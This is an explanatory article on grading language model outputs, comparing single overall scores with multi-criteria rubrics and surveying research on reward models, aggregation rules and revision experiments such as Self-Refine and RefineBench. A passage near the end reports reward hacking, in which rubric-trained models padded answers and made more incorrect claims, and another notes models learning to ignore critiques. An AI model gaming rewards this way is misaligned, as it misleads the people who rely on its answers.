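# One overall score or several criteria: how evaluations of language model outputs guide revision

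## What the two formats are and how each feeds a revision

Evaluating a language model's output means grading text that a program such as ChatGPT has generated. Developers use the grades to compare models, to train them, and to improve an individual draft before anyone relies on it. The grade can be a single score for the text's overall quality. It can also be a multi-criteria evaluation, in which the grader gives a separate result for each of several named qualities, called criteria, such as whether a summary is true to its source and whether it is short enough.

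Teachers used both formats long before language models existed. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading by criteria, takes its terms for them from educational research. Grading is "holistic" when a marker gives one overall score and "analytic" when the marker scores each criterion independently.

### Where a single score comes from

A single score usually comes from a reward model or from a judge. A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to output a number instead of text. The raw material is a large set of comparisons: people see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual method, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. Each output has a hidden score r, and the chance that a person prefers output A to output B depends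 only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To get r from a language model, engineers add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number. They then train the whole model to minimise the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), which makes the choices people made as probable as possible. The data record which output people chose but not why, so rejecting a summary for a false date and rejecting it for padding produce the same record.

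Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result. The two outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so the constant can vary from prompt to prompt, and a 2.7 for a summary of one article need not indicate the same quality as a 2.7 for a summary of another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure. The formula also assumes that one number determines which output people prefer, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the assumptions that often fail in practice.

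A judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate outputs. In a widely used prompt from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the judge first writes an explanation and then rates the answer from 1 to 10. A written explanation of what is right or wrong with an output is called a critique. A companion prompt for comparing two answers lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but asks the judge only to pick the better answer or declare a tie. This evaluation is not multi-criteria, even though its instructions name six qualities, because it produces only one result.

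### Verdicts on a rubric

A rubric is a written set of criteria, often with weights and descriptions of performance levels. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), adds that a judge should be able to check each criterion on its own. A rubric made up of yes-or-no questions is a checklist. The judge's result on one criterion is a verdict, which can be a yes or no answer or a rating. Ratings depend heavily on the level descriptions. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), human raters scored accuracy from 1 to 7. A summary could get a 7 only if nothing in it was incorrect or misleading, and even a tiny addition that the original post did not support lowered the score to 5.

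HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with grading criteria, is an example of checklist judging. The judge gets a separate prompt for each criterion, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces. The prompt contains the conversation and a single item, such as whether the answer tells the user to go to the hospital if unconscious. The judge returns an explanation and a "met" or "not met", and an item with several parts counts as met only if every part is. The judge also sees whether an item carries positive or negative points, as *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, documents. A reviser needs this information too, because "met" on an item that describes a fault means the answer has that fault.

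Autorubric likewise makes one call per criterion, and lets the judge mark a criterion as one it cannot assess. Rao and Callison-Burch chose separate calls to reduce the halo effect, in which an overall impression or one quality pulls the scores on other criteria towards it. A system can later combine the verdicts into one number. The writing tool in *iRULER* (2026), for example, displays a weighted total out of 100 beside the separate scores.

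This section uses four criteria as examples and illustrates them all with one short news text, which *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) reprints as a basis for sample errors. According to the text, the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Scientists had first sequenced the virus's DNA, identified candidate vaccines and run successful trials. When the text was written, COVID-19 vaccine trials were under way, but a vaccine was considered unlikely that year.

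- Faithfulness: the summary neither distorts the article nor adds anything that a reader could not infer from it. A summary that dates the approval to 2014 fails.
- Completeness: the summary includes all the key facts. One that leaves out COVID-19 fails.
- Conciseness: the summary includes nothing beyond the key facts. One that remarks that the article deals with two diseases fails.
- Toxicity: the text contains insulting, hateful or threatening language, so here a low rating is the good one. A summary that calls the people waiting for a vaccine idiots fails, and a judge can see that without opening the article.

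Song and colleagues turn the first three into percentages. Faithfulness is the share of summary sentences without a factual error, completeness is the share of key facts that the summary covers, and conciseness is the share of summary sentences that convey at least one key fact. A person or a language model lists the key facts beforehand. The judge labels every sentence with an error type or "no error" and notes which sentences match which key fact, so the percentages come with a record of where the faults are. *UniSumEval* (2024) has human annotators use the same three criteria, arguing that the older labels "coherence" and "relevance" are too ambiguous for detailed work.

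### Three jobs in a revision loop

In a revision loop, a model writes a draft, an evaluator grades it, and the model rewrites it using the evaluation, repeating until a stopping rule ends the process. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the same model writes the draft, the feedback and the rewrite, for up to four rounds. An evaluation can be used to choose between drafts, decide when to stop, and identify what to change.

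A single overall score is enough to choose among outputs, unless the top scores tie. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N outputs, a reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one without rewriting it. The reward model's scale has no fixed zero point, but this doesn't affect the choice because all N outputs answer the same prompt. Revision loops also need to choose among drafts, because the last one is not always the best. Madaan and colleagues saw rewrites improve in one respect and get worse in another, so they had the model score each aspect separately to pick a balanced version.

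A score can also be used to decide when to stop revising, provided its values have a known meaning. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) derives the optimal stopping rule for a score between 0 and 1. After each round, the system estimates how much further rounds would improve on the best draft so far, and it stops when that gain no longer exceeds their cost. In tests of three commercial models on 50 programming tasks, most of the improvement over ten rounds came in the first three or four. The score was based on the code's measured running time and memory use, and code that failed its tests scored 0. With a reward model, someone would first have to determine which scores count as good enough, possibly separately for each prompt.

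A yes-or-no judgement can also end a revision loop, but a lenient judge ends it too soon. When *ATLAS* (2026) let the judge stop Self-Refine, the judge accepted the first draft on most questions, so Self-Refine did not revise those answers.

A single overall score doesn't show the writer what to change. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cup of coffee. If a customer only gives the coffee a low mark, the barista has to guess what is wrong. If the customer complains that the temperature is not right, the barista knows what to fix but not whether to make the coffee hotter or colder. "Too hot" supplies the direction. A verdict on a criterion is often like the complaint about temperature, although some criteria imply a direction. For example, a summary that fails on conciseness needs to be shorter.

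A writer can still get some guidance from scores alone. Nie and colleagues point out that a model with a history of drafts and scores might compare them to work out how to revise. This requires extra drafts, and because a rewrite usually changes several things at once, it is hard to know which change affected the score.

How much feedback helps varies by task. Madaan and colleagues compared specific feedback, generic feedback ("improve the efficiency of the code") and no feedback. The results were 43.2, 31.2 and 0 for rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment, but differed less for speeding up code, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that free-text critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a number, so a loop that ranks drafts will generally need a score as well.

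### Two summaries with the same grade

Here are two invented summaries of the Ebola article. Summary A reads: "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. Scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, identify candidates and run successful trials. A COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year, though trials have begun." Summary B gives the right year, 2019, and has the same second and third sentences, but adds: "The Ebola outbreak began in 2014. The article deals with two diseases. One of them is Ebola."

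Suppose a judge gives both summaries 3 out of 5. The reviser learns little more than that each could be improved. The fault could be an error, a gap, padding or an ugly tone. A reviser who guesses padding and trims Summary A may cut true sentences and keep the false date. One who guesses a gap and expands Summary B makes it worse. The tied scores also don't help anyone choose between the summaries, even if most readers would prefer a wordy summary to a false one.

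We can apply the percentages using five key facts: the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine, the approval came in 2019, scientists went through the three steps, a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year, and trials for it have begun.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 3 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |
| Faithfulness | 67% (2 of 3 sentences) | 100% |
| Completeness | 80% (4 of 5 key facts) | 100% |
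| Conciseness | 100% | 50% (3 of 6 sentences) |
| Toxicity | none | none |

The reviser of Summary A should check its claims against the article and leave the length alone, while the reviser of Summary B should delete sentences without changing the facts. In Summary A, the wrong year lowers two percentages because it makes a sentence false and also leaves a key fact uncovered. A reviser who responds to the 80% by adding a sentence, instead of correcting the year, will be fixing the wrong problem.

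The 67% also doesn't identify the false sentence. A critique would do so by saying, "2014 is the year of the outbreak; the article dates the approval to 2019." A capable model with the article in front of it might find the error after seeing only a score of 3, or no score at all, and the better it is at this, the less useful the separate verdicts are. But it isn't safe to rely on the model finding the error. When Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT check its own mathematics, in 94% of cases its feedback was that everything looked good.

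### Number of criteria and presence of a critique

A page of annotated verdicts differs from "3 out of 5" in how many things the judge scores and whether the result includes a critique. These two features can vary independently, which gives four formats, shown here for Summary A.

| | No critique | With a critique |
|---|---|---|
| One thing scored | "3 out of 5" (a reward model's score is of this kind) | "3 out of 5. The approval date is wrong; the article gives 2019." |
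| Several criteria scored | "Faithfulness 67%, completeness 80%, conciseness 100%" | The same percentages, plus "Sentence 1 gives the year of the outbreak as the year of approval." |

Comparing the top left cell (one overall score, no critique) with the bottom right (several criteria, with a critique) can show that the combination helps, but not whether the criteria or the critique is responsible. A researcher has to compare cells in the same column to isolate the effect of the number of criteria, and cells in the same row to isolate the effect of the critique. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) stays in the top row. It judges solutions only on correctness, and its feedback is either a bare notice that a solution is incorrect or a step-by-step critique. *CriticGen* (2026) stays in the bottom row. With the rubric unchanged, training the model without written reasons slightly lowered its rate of successful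 refinements, from 62.35 to 60.48, and training it without suggestions lowered the rate to 61.57, also a small difference.

More detailed feedback does not always lead to a better revision. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate that a grade from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while a text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) could carry up to 17,600. They stress that this is a limit on capacity, not a measure of useful guidance. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) fixed the score, main issue and recommendation for each machine translation and varied only how much supporting detail the reviser saw. Short critiques led to better revisions than long ones in all 42 combinations of model and language direction, with averages of 83.30 and 80.67 on an automatic quality measure. The unrevised translations averaged 83.46,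 so revising with long critiques lowered average quality, while revising with short ones lowered it only slightly.

The two columns are also harder to tell apart when criteria are very specific. In the guided setting of *RefineBench* (2025), the writer receives the checklist items that its last answer failed. A failed item such as "states that the approval came in 2019" amounts to an instruction, although nobody has commented on the draft itself. A result such as "Faithfulness: no" gives the writer far less information about what to change.

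## Formal arguments about what a single number leaves out

Before a system can rank drafts by their verdicts, it has to turn each draft's verdicts into one number. The usual rule is a weighted sum. Each criterion has a weight w, and its verdict v is 1 if the draft meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A criterion that describes a fault counts as met when the draft avoids the fault. For a rubric with K criteria, the score is

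S = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K·v_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* that this makes scores comparable across prompts with different rubrics. But the score does not record which criteria the draft met. Ten equally weighted criteria allow 1,024 patterns of met and unmet but only 11 scores, and 252 of those patterns share the score 0.5.

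### Five aggregation rules on the same verdicts

Here are three more invented summaries of the Ebola article. Draft 1 is accurate but padded, and it leaves out COVID-19. Draft 2 covers everything briefly but gives the wrong year for the approval. Draft 3 is accurate and complete, but it is padded and calls the people waiting for a vaccine idiots. A judge rates each draft from 1 to 5 on four criteria, where 5 is always best, and a criterion counts as met if the draft gets a 4 or 5 on it.

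| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (weight 3) | 5, met | 2, not met | 5, met |
| Completeness (weight 2) | 3, not met | 5, met | 5, met |
| Freedom from toxicity (weight 2) | 5, met | 5, met | 1, not met |
| Conciseness (weight 1) | 3, not met | 5, met | 3, not met |
| **Weighted sum** | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| **All-or-nothing** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Lowest criterion** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
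| **Judge's own overall grade (invented)** | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Rubric Response Theory** | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The weighted sum gives all three drafts the same score, although each needs a different repair. Adding up the ratings instead of the yes-or-no verdicts would give these drafts different totals (34, 31 and 30 out of 40), but other sets of ratings would still tie.

The all-or-nothing rule gives a score of 1 only to a draft that meets every criterion. That makes it a clear stopping rule, but it can't rank drafts that all fall short, and a reviser who removes the padding from Draft 1 sees no change in the score. The same problem arises in training with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method that generates several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer scores 0, the group provides no training signal. *Improving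 Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore requires a reward to differ whenever answers differ in quality, and to preserve partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the judge's mistakes. On a ten-item rubric, a judge that wrongly fails 5% of criteria at random would reject about 40% of flawless drafts.

The lowest-criterion rule scores a draft by its worst rating. It is identical to the all-or-nothing rule when verdicts are yes-or-no, but with ratings it can rank imperfect drafts. It suits cases where one failure ruins the text, as the insult does in Draft 3. But improving the other criteria doesn't raise the score, so trimming Draft 3 to a perfect 5 on conciseness would leave it at 1. A single mistaken rating can also determine the result.

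A judge can instead read the whole rubric and give its own overall grade. It may then treat toxicity as disqualifying even if the rubric has no such rule, and it may account for criteria that depend on others. Chen and colleagues warn that a plain sum ignores such dependencies. For example, an item that rewards explaining why the approval came in 2019 should earn nothing if the summary dates the approval to 2014. However, nobody can inspect the weights the judge used or be sure it used the same ones for the next draft.

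Lan and colleagues also argue that averaging makes good answers harder to tell from mediocre ones because it narrows the spread of scores. They group criteria into five classes, such as accuracy and completeness, and prove that the weighted average varies less from answer to answer than the score for any one class. The proof assumes that the class scores are equally variable and not perfectly correlated. If five equally weighted classes were uncorrelated, the average would have a fifth of the variance of each class. When they sampled 16 answers per prompt on HealthBench, the variance was 0.10 for the combined score and between 0.16 and 0.20 for the classes.

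The theorem alone doesn't establish that. GRPO divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, so shrinking all the differences by the same factor has no effect. The size of the real differences relative to the judge's errors does matter, and averaging also reduces those errors. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) derives this benefit for errors that are independent across criteria. Averaging does harm when it cancels real differences, as in the table, where Draft 2's better completeness offsets its false date.

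### Rubric Response Theory

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. Examiners have long known that questions differ in how hard they are and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. Rubric Response Theory treats each criterion as a question of this kind and gives it two parameters. The difficulty b is the level of quality at which a draft has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination a determines how sharply the chance rises around that level. A draft of quality z meets the criterion with probability

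P(met) = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The method then looks for the value of z that best explains all the verdicts on a draft, starting from the assumption that quality follows a bell curve centred on 0. That value is the draft's score. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and training updates the network as new verdicts come in.

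The table uses a discrimination of 1 for every criterion, a spread of 1 for the bell curve, and difficulties of 1 for faithfulness, 0 for completeness and conciseness, and −1 for freedom from toxicity. A draft of average quality would then be faithful 16% of the time and free of toxicity 84% of the time. The three-way tie disappears, but Draft 2, the summary with the false date, comes first. It meets three criteria while the others meet two, and the weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1 are no longer used. If faithfulness had a discrimination of 2, Draft 1 would overtake Draft 2, at 0.57 to 0.52.

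So the method changes what the score means. Weights reflect how much someone cares about each criterion, whereas a and b measure how informative a verdict is about a quality that all the criteria are supposed to share. Yazdani and colleagues assume that a better draft is more likely to meet each criterion, but they suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need several quality values. The assumption is doubtful for completeness and conciseness, since adding facts helps the first and can hurt the second. On their own data it held up fairly well, with one quality value accounting for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts.

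The choice of curve also affects the ranking. With the logistic curve, which reward models use for preferences, Yazdani and colleagues prove that the ranking depends only on the sum of the discriminations of the criteria met, which is again a weighted sum with learned weights. Under the normal curve, meeting a hard criterion raises the estimate more than meeting an easy one, and failing a hard one lowers it less. With all discriminations equal, the normal curve separated 83.3% of answer pairs that met the same number of criteria on a medical dataset and 39.3% on a science dataset, while the logistic curve separated none. Under both curves, a draft that meets every criterion another draft meets, plus one more, always scores higher.

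Ties were not very common to begin with. In groups of eight answers, the method reduced the share of tied pairs from 5.8% to 3.6% on the medical data and from 20.6% to 19.1% on the science data. When used as a training reward for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, it led to an average share of criteria met across four datasets that was 1.7 percentage points higher than the weighted sum did. The difference was −0.2 points for a smaller Qwen model and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. With one training run per condition, these results are weak evidence of a general improvement.

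The more practical benefit may be that fewer criteria need judging. The system can use the two parameters to choose the unjudged criterion that would reveal most about the answers at hand, and skip the others. Training with only half of the criteria judged scored within 0.1 points of weighted-sum training with all of them judged.

### A direction of improvement

All five rules produce a number for ranking, so a reviser has the same problem as with the two summaries that both scored 3 out of 5. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* that critiques lose their content in the same way when they are turned into scores. For example, "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become 0.8.

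*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) offers a mathematical argument for feedback in words. Its method keeps the best draft so far and has a language model improve it using all past feedback. An evaluator then chooses between the new version and the old one and explains why. The method keeps the chosen version and adds the explanation to the feedback history either way.

For the theory, they represent a draft as a point z in a space with d dimensions, one for each feature that a reviser could vary. Quality is a height r(z) above this space, and improving the draft means climbing. The slope at a point gives the steepest way up. A critique supplies a direction that equals α times the slope on average, with random errors whose variance is at most σ² times the squared length of the slope. Two constants describe the landscape: L limits how abruptly the slope can change, and μ guarantees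 that the ground is steep wherever the draft is far below the best height. With a suitable step size, the expected gap to the best draft after T rounds is at most

(1 − μα² / (L(α² + σ²)))^T × the initial gap

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. If L/μ is 10 and both α and σ² are 1, each round removes 5% of the remaining gap, so about 90 rounds remove 99% of the original gap, whether a draft has 2 features or 2,000.

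Best-of-N selection, by contrast, uses scores only to pick a winner. Lee and colleagues prove that if the N drafts lie at random in a d-dimensional ball around the best point, the expected gap shrinks only as N^(−2/d). Cutting the gap to a tenth takes about 10 times as many drafts with 2 dimensions, 100,000 times as many with 10, and 10 billion times as many with 20. They prove that the number of trials needed to test every point on a grid grows exponentially in a similar way.

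This comparison overstates the advantage of words over scores, because neither best-of-N nor grid search uses the score of one attempt to choose the next. Lee and colleagues describe the exponential slowdown as a problem for score-based methods in general, but prove it only for these two methods. On the same smooth landscape, a reviser with exact scores could change one feature at a time, observe how the score changes, and estimate the whole slope from about d + 1 scores. The number of scores needed would then grow in proportion to d instead of exponentially.

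Lee and colleagues show that critiques lose their advantage if each one reveals the slope along only one randomly chosen dimension, because the number of critiques needed then also grows in proportion to d. Many real critiques, such as "the date is wrong", concern only one feature. A good judge would pick the most serious fault instead of a random one, which should help, but the dimension-free result requires feedback on everything that matters at once.

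The assumptions about feedback quality fail in several recognisable situations:

- The critic sees no fault. Then α is 0 and the formula promises no progress at all. ChatGPT came close to this when it approved nearly all of its own mathematics in the Self-Refine experiments.
- The draft is already good. The theory requires errors to shrink along with the slope, so criticism must become more precise as less remains to fix. A judge that always finds something to complain about will eventually push a good draft around at random.
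- Improvement requires a detour. Reorganising a text can make it worse before it gets better, and a process that accepts only immediate improvements may never get there.
- The reviser doesn't act on the feedback. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, note that a model trained simply to earn rewards over several turns may learn to ignore the critiques.

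Lee and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their method, without claiming a guarantee for text. They also tested how much the feedback contributed when a model designed drug-like molecules for six protein targets. Full feedback gave the best average score of their feedback variants on all six. Its lead over best-of-N sampling without feedback ranged from 0.5 points (9.3 against 8.8) to 4.4 (10.6 against 6.2). Minimal feedback beat no feedback on only three targets. But the full feedback included chemical properties and comparisons with known compounds, so it gave the model new facts about chemistry as well as a direction.

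The evaluator in Feedback Descent makes one overall comparison and adds a written critique. The paper's argument is therefore about written feedback, and it applies only partly to separate criteria, because only some failed criteria indicate which way to revise the output.

### What a single score does well

A single score is enough for choosing between drafts. If a reader can rank a set of drafts consistently, numbering them from worst to best captures that ranking exactly. Separate criteria often give no ranking. For example, none of the three drafts in the table is at least as good as another on every criterion. If four criteria were unrelated and never tied, one of two drafts would beat the other on all four in only one case in eight. In the other seven, someone has to decide how much added completeness makes up for a given loss of conciseness.

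When a rewrite fixes one fault and introduces another, a revision loop needs a way to determine whether to keep it. A reward model applies trade-offs learned from people's choices, and a weighted sum applies weights chosen by the rubric's author. The result may be bad, but the loop can proceed. With separate verdicts and no rule for combining them, the loop has no way to choose between the two versions.

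Luo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton's long-standing reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. They quote it to challenge its influence on language model training. But the hypothesis and their complaint about lost information can both be true, because a number can define which draft is best without helping anyone write it.

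Many systems that seem to use several criteria also end up with one number. *Rubric-Grounded RL* describes its method as ordinary training on a single reward, except that the reward is first split into criteria. When outputs are ranked, a rubric score of 5/8 is as uninformative as a 5/8 from a reward model. But the rubric system judged each criterion separately before adding up the results, and it can still pass those judgments to the reviser.

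### Does every finite rubric miss something?

Chen and colleagues claim in their survey of rubrics that a theorem confirms the failure of scalar rewards. They write that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is a true reward function that the set completely fails to capture. Later in the survey, they also cite the theorem as a fundamental limit on rubrics.

*CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024), which proposes judges that write new criteria for each prompt, includes a theorem about fixed criteria. Let R be a reward that expresses what someone really wants. The theorem states that for any fixed set of criteria that assign numbers to outputs, there is a non-constant R that has zero correlation with every weighted sum of those criteria. In that case, no weighted sum predicts R better than guessing the average reward every time.

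The proof treats each criterion as a vector in a space of possible scoring functions, where two vectors at right angles have zero correlation. The n criteria span at most n dimensions. With enough different outputs, the space has more than n dimensions, so some vector R is at right angles to all of the criteria.

Suppose four kinds of summary are equally common: faithful and complete, faithful only, complete only, and neither. An unusual reader gives a reward of 1 to summaries with both qualities or neither, and 0 to the rest. The average reward is then ½ for faithful summaries, and also for unfaithful, complete and incomplete ones. As a result, no weighted sum of the two verdicts predicts the reward better than a constant guess of ½. Anyone who sees both verdicts can still work out the reward exactly, so the failure comes from adding the verdicts rather than from the criteria.

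A more realistic failure occurs when nobody measures something the reader wants. If a reader only wants summaries in Spanish, and language is unrelated to faithfulness or completeness, no rule for combining those two verdicts will help. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it doesn't show that any person would have the missed reward.

The theorem also doesn't favour rubrics over single scores. It sets no minimum for n, so it applies to a reward model, which counts as a fixed set with one member, as well as to a rubric with 10,000 criteria. More criteria do leave less room for failure. Any reward uncorrelated with each of several criteria is also uncorrelated with their fixed sum, but the reverse is not true, so keeping the verdicts separate can preserve information that a sum discards. This advantage over a sum of the same criteria doesn't extend to reward models in general,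 because a reward model may capture qualities that the rubric's author forgot. The survey's second use of the theorem, against fixed rubrics, is closer to what Gupta and colleagues argue. But Chen and colleagues go too far when they add that the probability of a fixed rubric matching the true reward approaches zero as tasks become more diverse, because the theorem contains no probabilities of that kind.

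Gupta and colleagues suggest, as an informal conjecture, that criteria should adapt to each prompt. But their theorem also applies to a system that reads a prompt, writes criteria and returns a weighted score. Such a system is itself one fixed rule for scoring outputs, so it also fails to capture some reward. Adapting to the prompt helps only if the system predicts well what people want from that prompt. Gupta and colleagues also caution that their results illustrate how fixed criteria can fail, but don't show that such criteria perform badly in real settings.

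*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some empirical evidence of how real rubrics fall short. In the rubrics it analyses, 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% rewards it for avoiding something. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. A reviser following such a rubric therefore has many reasons to add text and few to remove it. Training on these rubrics coincided with longer answers and more incorrect claims.

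## Experiments on telling a model which criteria its draft failed

Early revision experiments mostly gave the writer feedback on one quality at a time. *Self-Correct* (Welleck and colleagues, 2023) and *CRITIC* (Gou and colleagues, 2024) both had models rewrite text using a toxicity score, which the two-by-two table of formats classes as one thing scored without a critique. *Self-Refine* compared specific, generic and no feedback without varying the number of criteria. *LLMRefine* compared feedback that pinpoints errors with a binary verdict and a single score. Cook and colleagues then used several criteria. In their method TICK, a model writes a checklist for an instruction and judges answers against it, and in STICK the model uses the results to revise its own answer.

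Early papers reported that models could improve their own answers, but later analyses found that they couldn't without good outside feedback. *RefineBench* tests whether models need this feedback by controlling how much they learn about the faults in their drafts.

### From no feedback to a list of failed items

The benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 domains, including mathematics (32%), humanities and social science (19%) and law (14%). The problems come from South Korean university essay questions, the California bar exam, Stanford mathematics and statistics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Each problem has a checklist of up to 23 items, with an average of 9.9. Some checklists came from the institutions that set the questions. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers corrected it by hand.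 Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 items and found 96.1% appropriate.

After each answer, GPT-4.1 checks every item and the writer gets another turn, up to five in all. An answer passes only if it meets every item, as under the all-or-nothing rule. The conditions differ in what the writer learns between turns:

- In unaided revision, it learns nothing and decides for itself whether to continue.
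- With the criteria shown, it sees the whole checklist but no verdicts.
- In guided revision, it sees the items that its last answer failed.
- In partially guided revision, it can get feedback on only half of the items.

| Answers that pass (%) | First answer | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, criteria shown | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
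| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

Unaided revision changed the pass rate only slightly, by between −2.5 and +2.6 points across all 34 models. Models typically stopped after three or four turns, although most of their answers still failed. DeepSeek-R1 spent far fewer tokens on reasoning after its first answer, and in a later turn quoted in the paper, it checks that the existing answer is consistent without trying another approach. Law was a partial exception, with gains of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

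With guidance, Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 18.7% to 98.4%. Small models gained less, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 30.1%. A strong first answer didn't guarantee that a model would use the feedback well. GPT-5 started ahead of Claude Opus 4.1, at 27.5%, but reached only 79.0%.

The condition that showed the model only the criteria is the most informative one for comparing formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 63.4 points higher with guidance than without it, and seeing the checklist alone produced 44.5 of those points. For the Llama model, it produced 43.6 out of 65.1. So roughly two-thirds of the benefit came from knowing what the judge would check, and the rest came from the verdicts on the draft.

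*RefineBench* concludes that models have some ability to fix faults but struggle to find them, which is probably part of the explanation. But a checklist drafted from a reference answer can also reveal parts of that answer, as the item about the 2019 approval does in the Ebola example.

The partially guided condition supports the same conclusion. When the writer got feedback on half of the items, it fixed those accurately but still struggled with the rest, so learning about some faults didn't help it find the others. A reviser told only that a summary leaves out COVID-19 will add it, but may well leave the false date uncorrected.

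Guided revision belongs in the cell for several criteria without a critique, since the writer gets a list of failed items and no comments on its draft. The same judge then grades the revision against the same checklist, so the near-perfect scores measure how well a model can satisfy a list it has been given. They don't show whether the answers also improved in ways the list doesn't cover. No condition gave the writer a single score, such as 7 out of 10, so we can't tell how much of the 63 points a single score would have produced.

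The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, but *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark in which models use software tools under many constraints, includes newer ones. When a model breaks a constraint, a checking program gives it detailed feedback, so the format is closest to several criteria with a critique. Models corrected violations of the toolset constraints fairly often, but they had much more trouble with constraints on their behaviour and responses. Extra reasoning helped some models and made others worse, and the researchers attribute the harm to models becoming more committed to a wrong approach. Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at correcting itself than the other models, but naming the broken rule is not always enough, at least for the weaker models.

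### Keeping the rubric away from the writer

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares judge settings for training, but it also tests revision with writers that never see the rubric and so can't copy answers from it. The revision test used 200 science and 200 medical questions, each with its own rubric, and two fairly small models as writers, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

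A judge first read the question, the answer and the rubric, and picked one to three hints from a fixed list of eight. The hints are generic, such as to check the facts, cover all parts of the question or fill in missing reasoning. The judge then wrote concrete feedback in a separate call that included the chosen hints but not the rubric, and the writer revised its answer once. Very little of the rubric can leak into the feedback, because there are only 92 ways to choose one to three hints out of eight, which amounts to about 6.5 bits of information.

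A different model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the results by rating every rubric item from 0 to 10 and taking the weighted total. One revision raised the average score by 1.1 to 22.8 points in all eight combinations of writer, judge and subject. In every matched comparison, gains were larger with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct as the judge than with GPT-OSS-20B, so the size of the gain depended heavily on which model wrote the feedback.

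This test belongs in the column with a critique, but it fits neither row exactly, because the judge used several criteria to diagnose the answer while the writer saw only prose, with no verdicts or score. Zhang and colleagues also compared the revisions only with the first answers, not with revisions made without feedback. Some of the gain could therefore come from having a second try, although the *RefineBench* results suggest that a second try alone helps little.

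They tested best-of-N selection on the same questions. The judge read the whole rubric, which had several criteria, but gave each answer only one overall score from 0 to 100, with no critique. The chosen answer beat a single answer in all 32 settings. The average gain was 7.8 points with 4 answers to choose from and 17.2 points with 40. The average quality of the answers hardly changed as N grew, so the improvement came from picking better ones.

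These results don't settle whether selecting or revising works better, because the methods use different amounts of computation. One revision takes two generated answers and two judge calls, best-of-4 takes four of each, and best-of-40 takes forty of each. The range of 1.1 to 22.8 points is also too wide to tell whether one revision does better or worse than best-of-4. Selection also has an advantage in this test, because the judge chooses with the same rubric that the grader uses later, while the reviser works without it.

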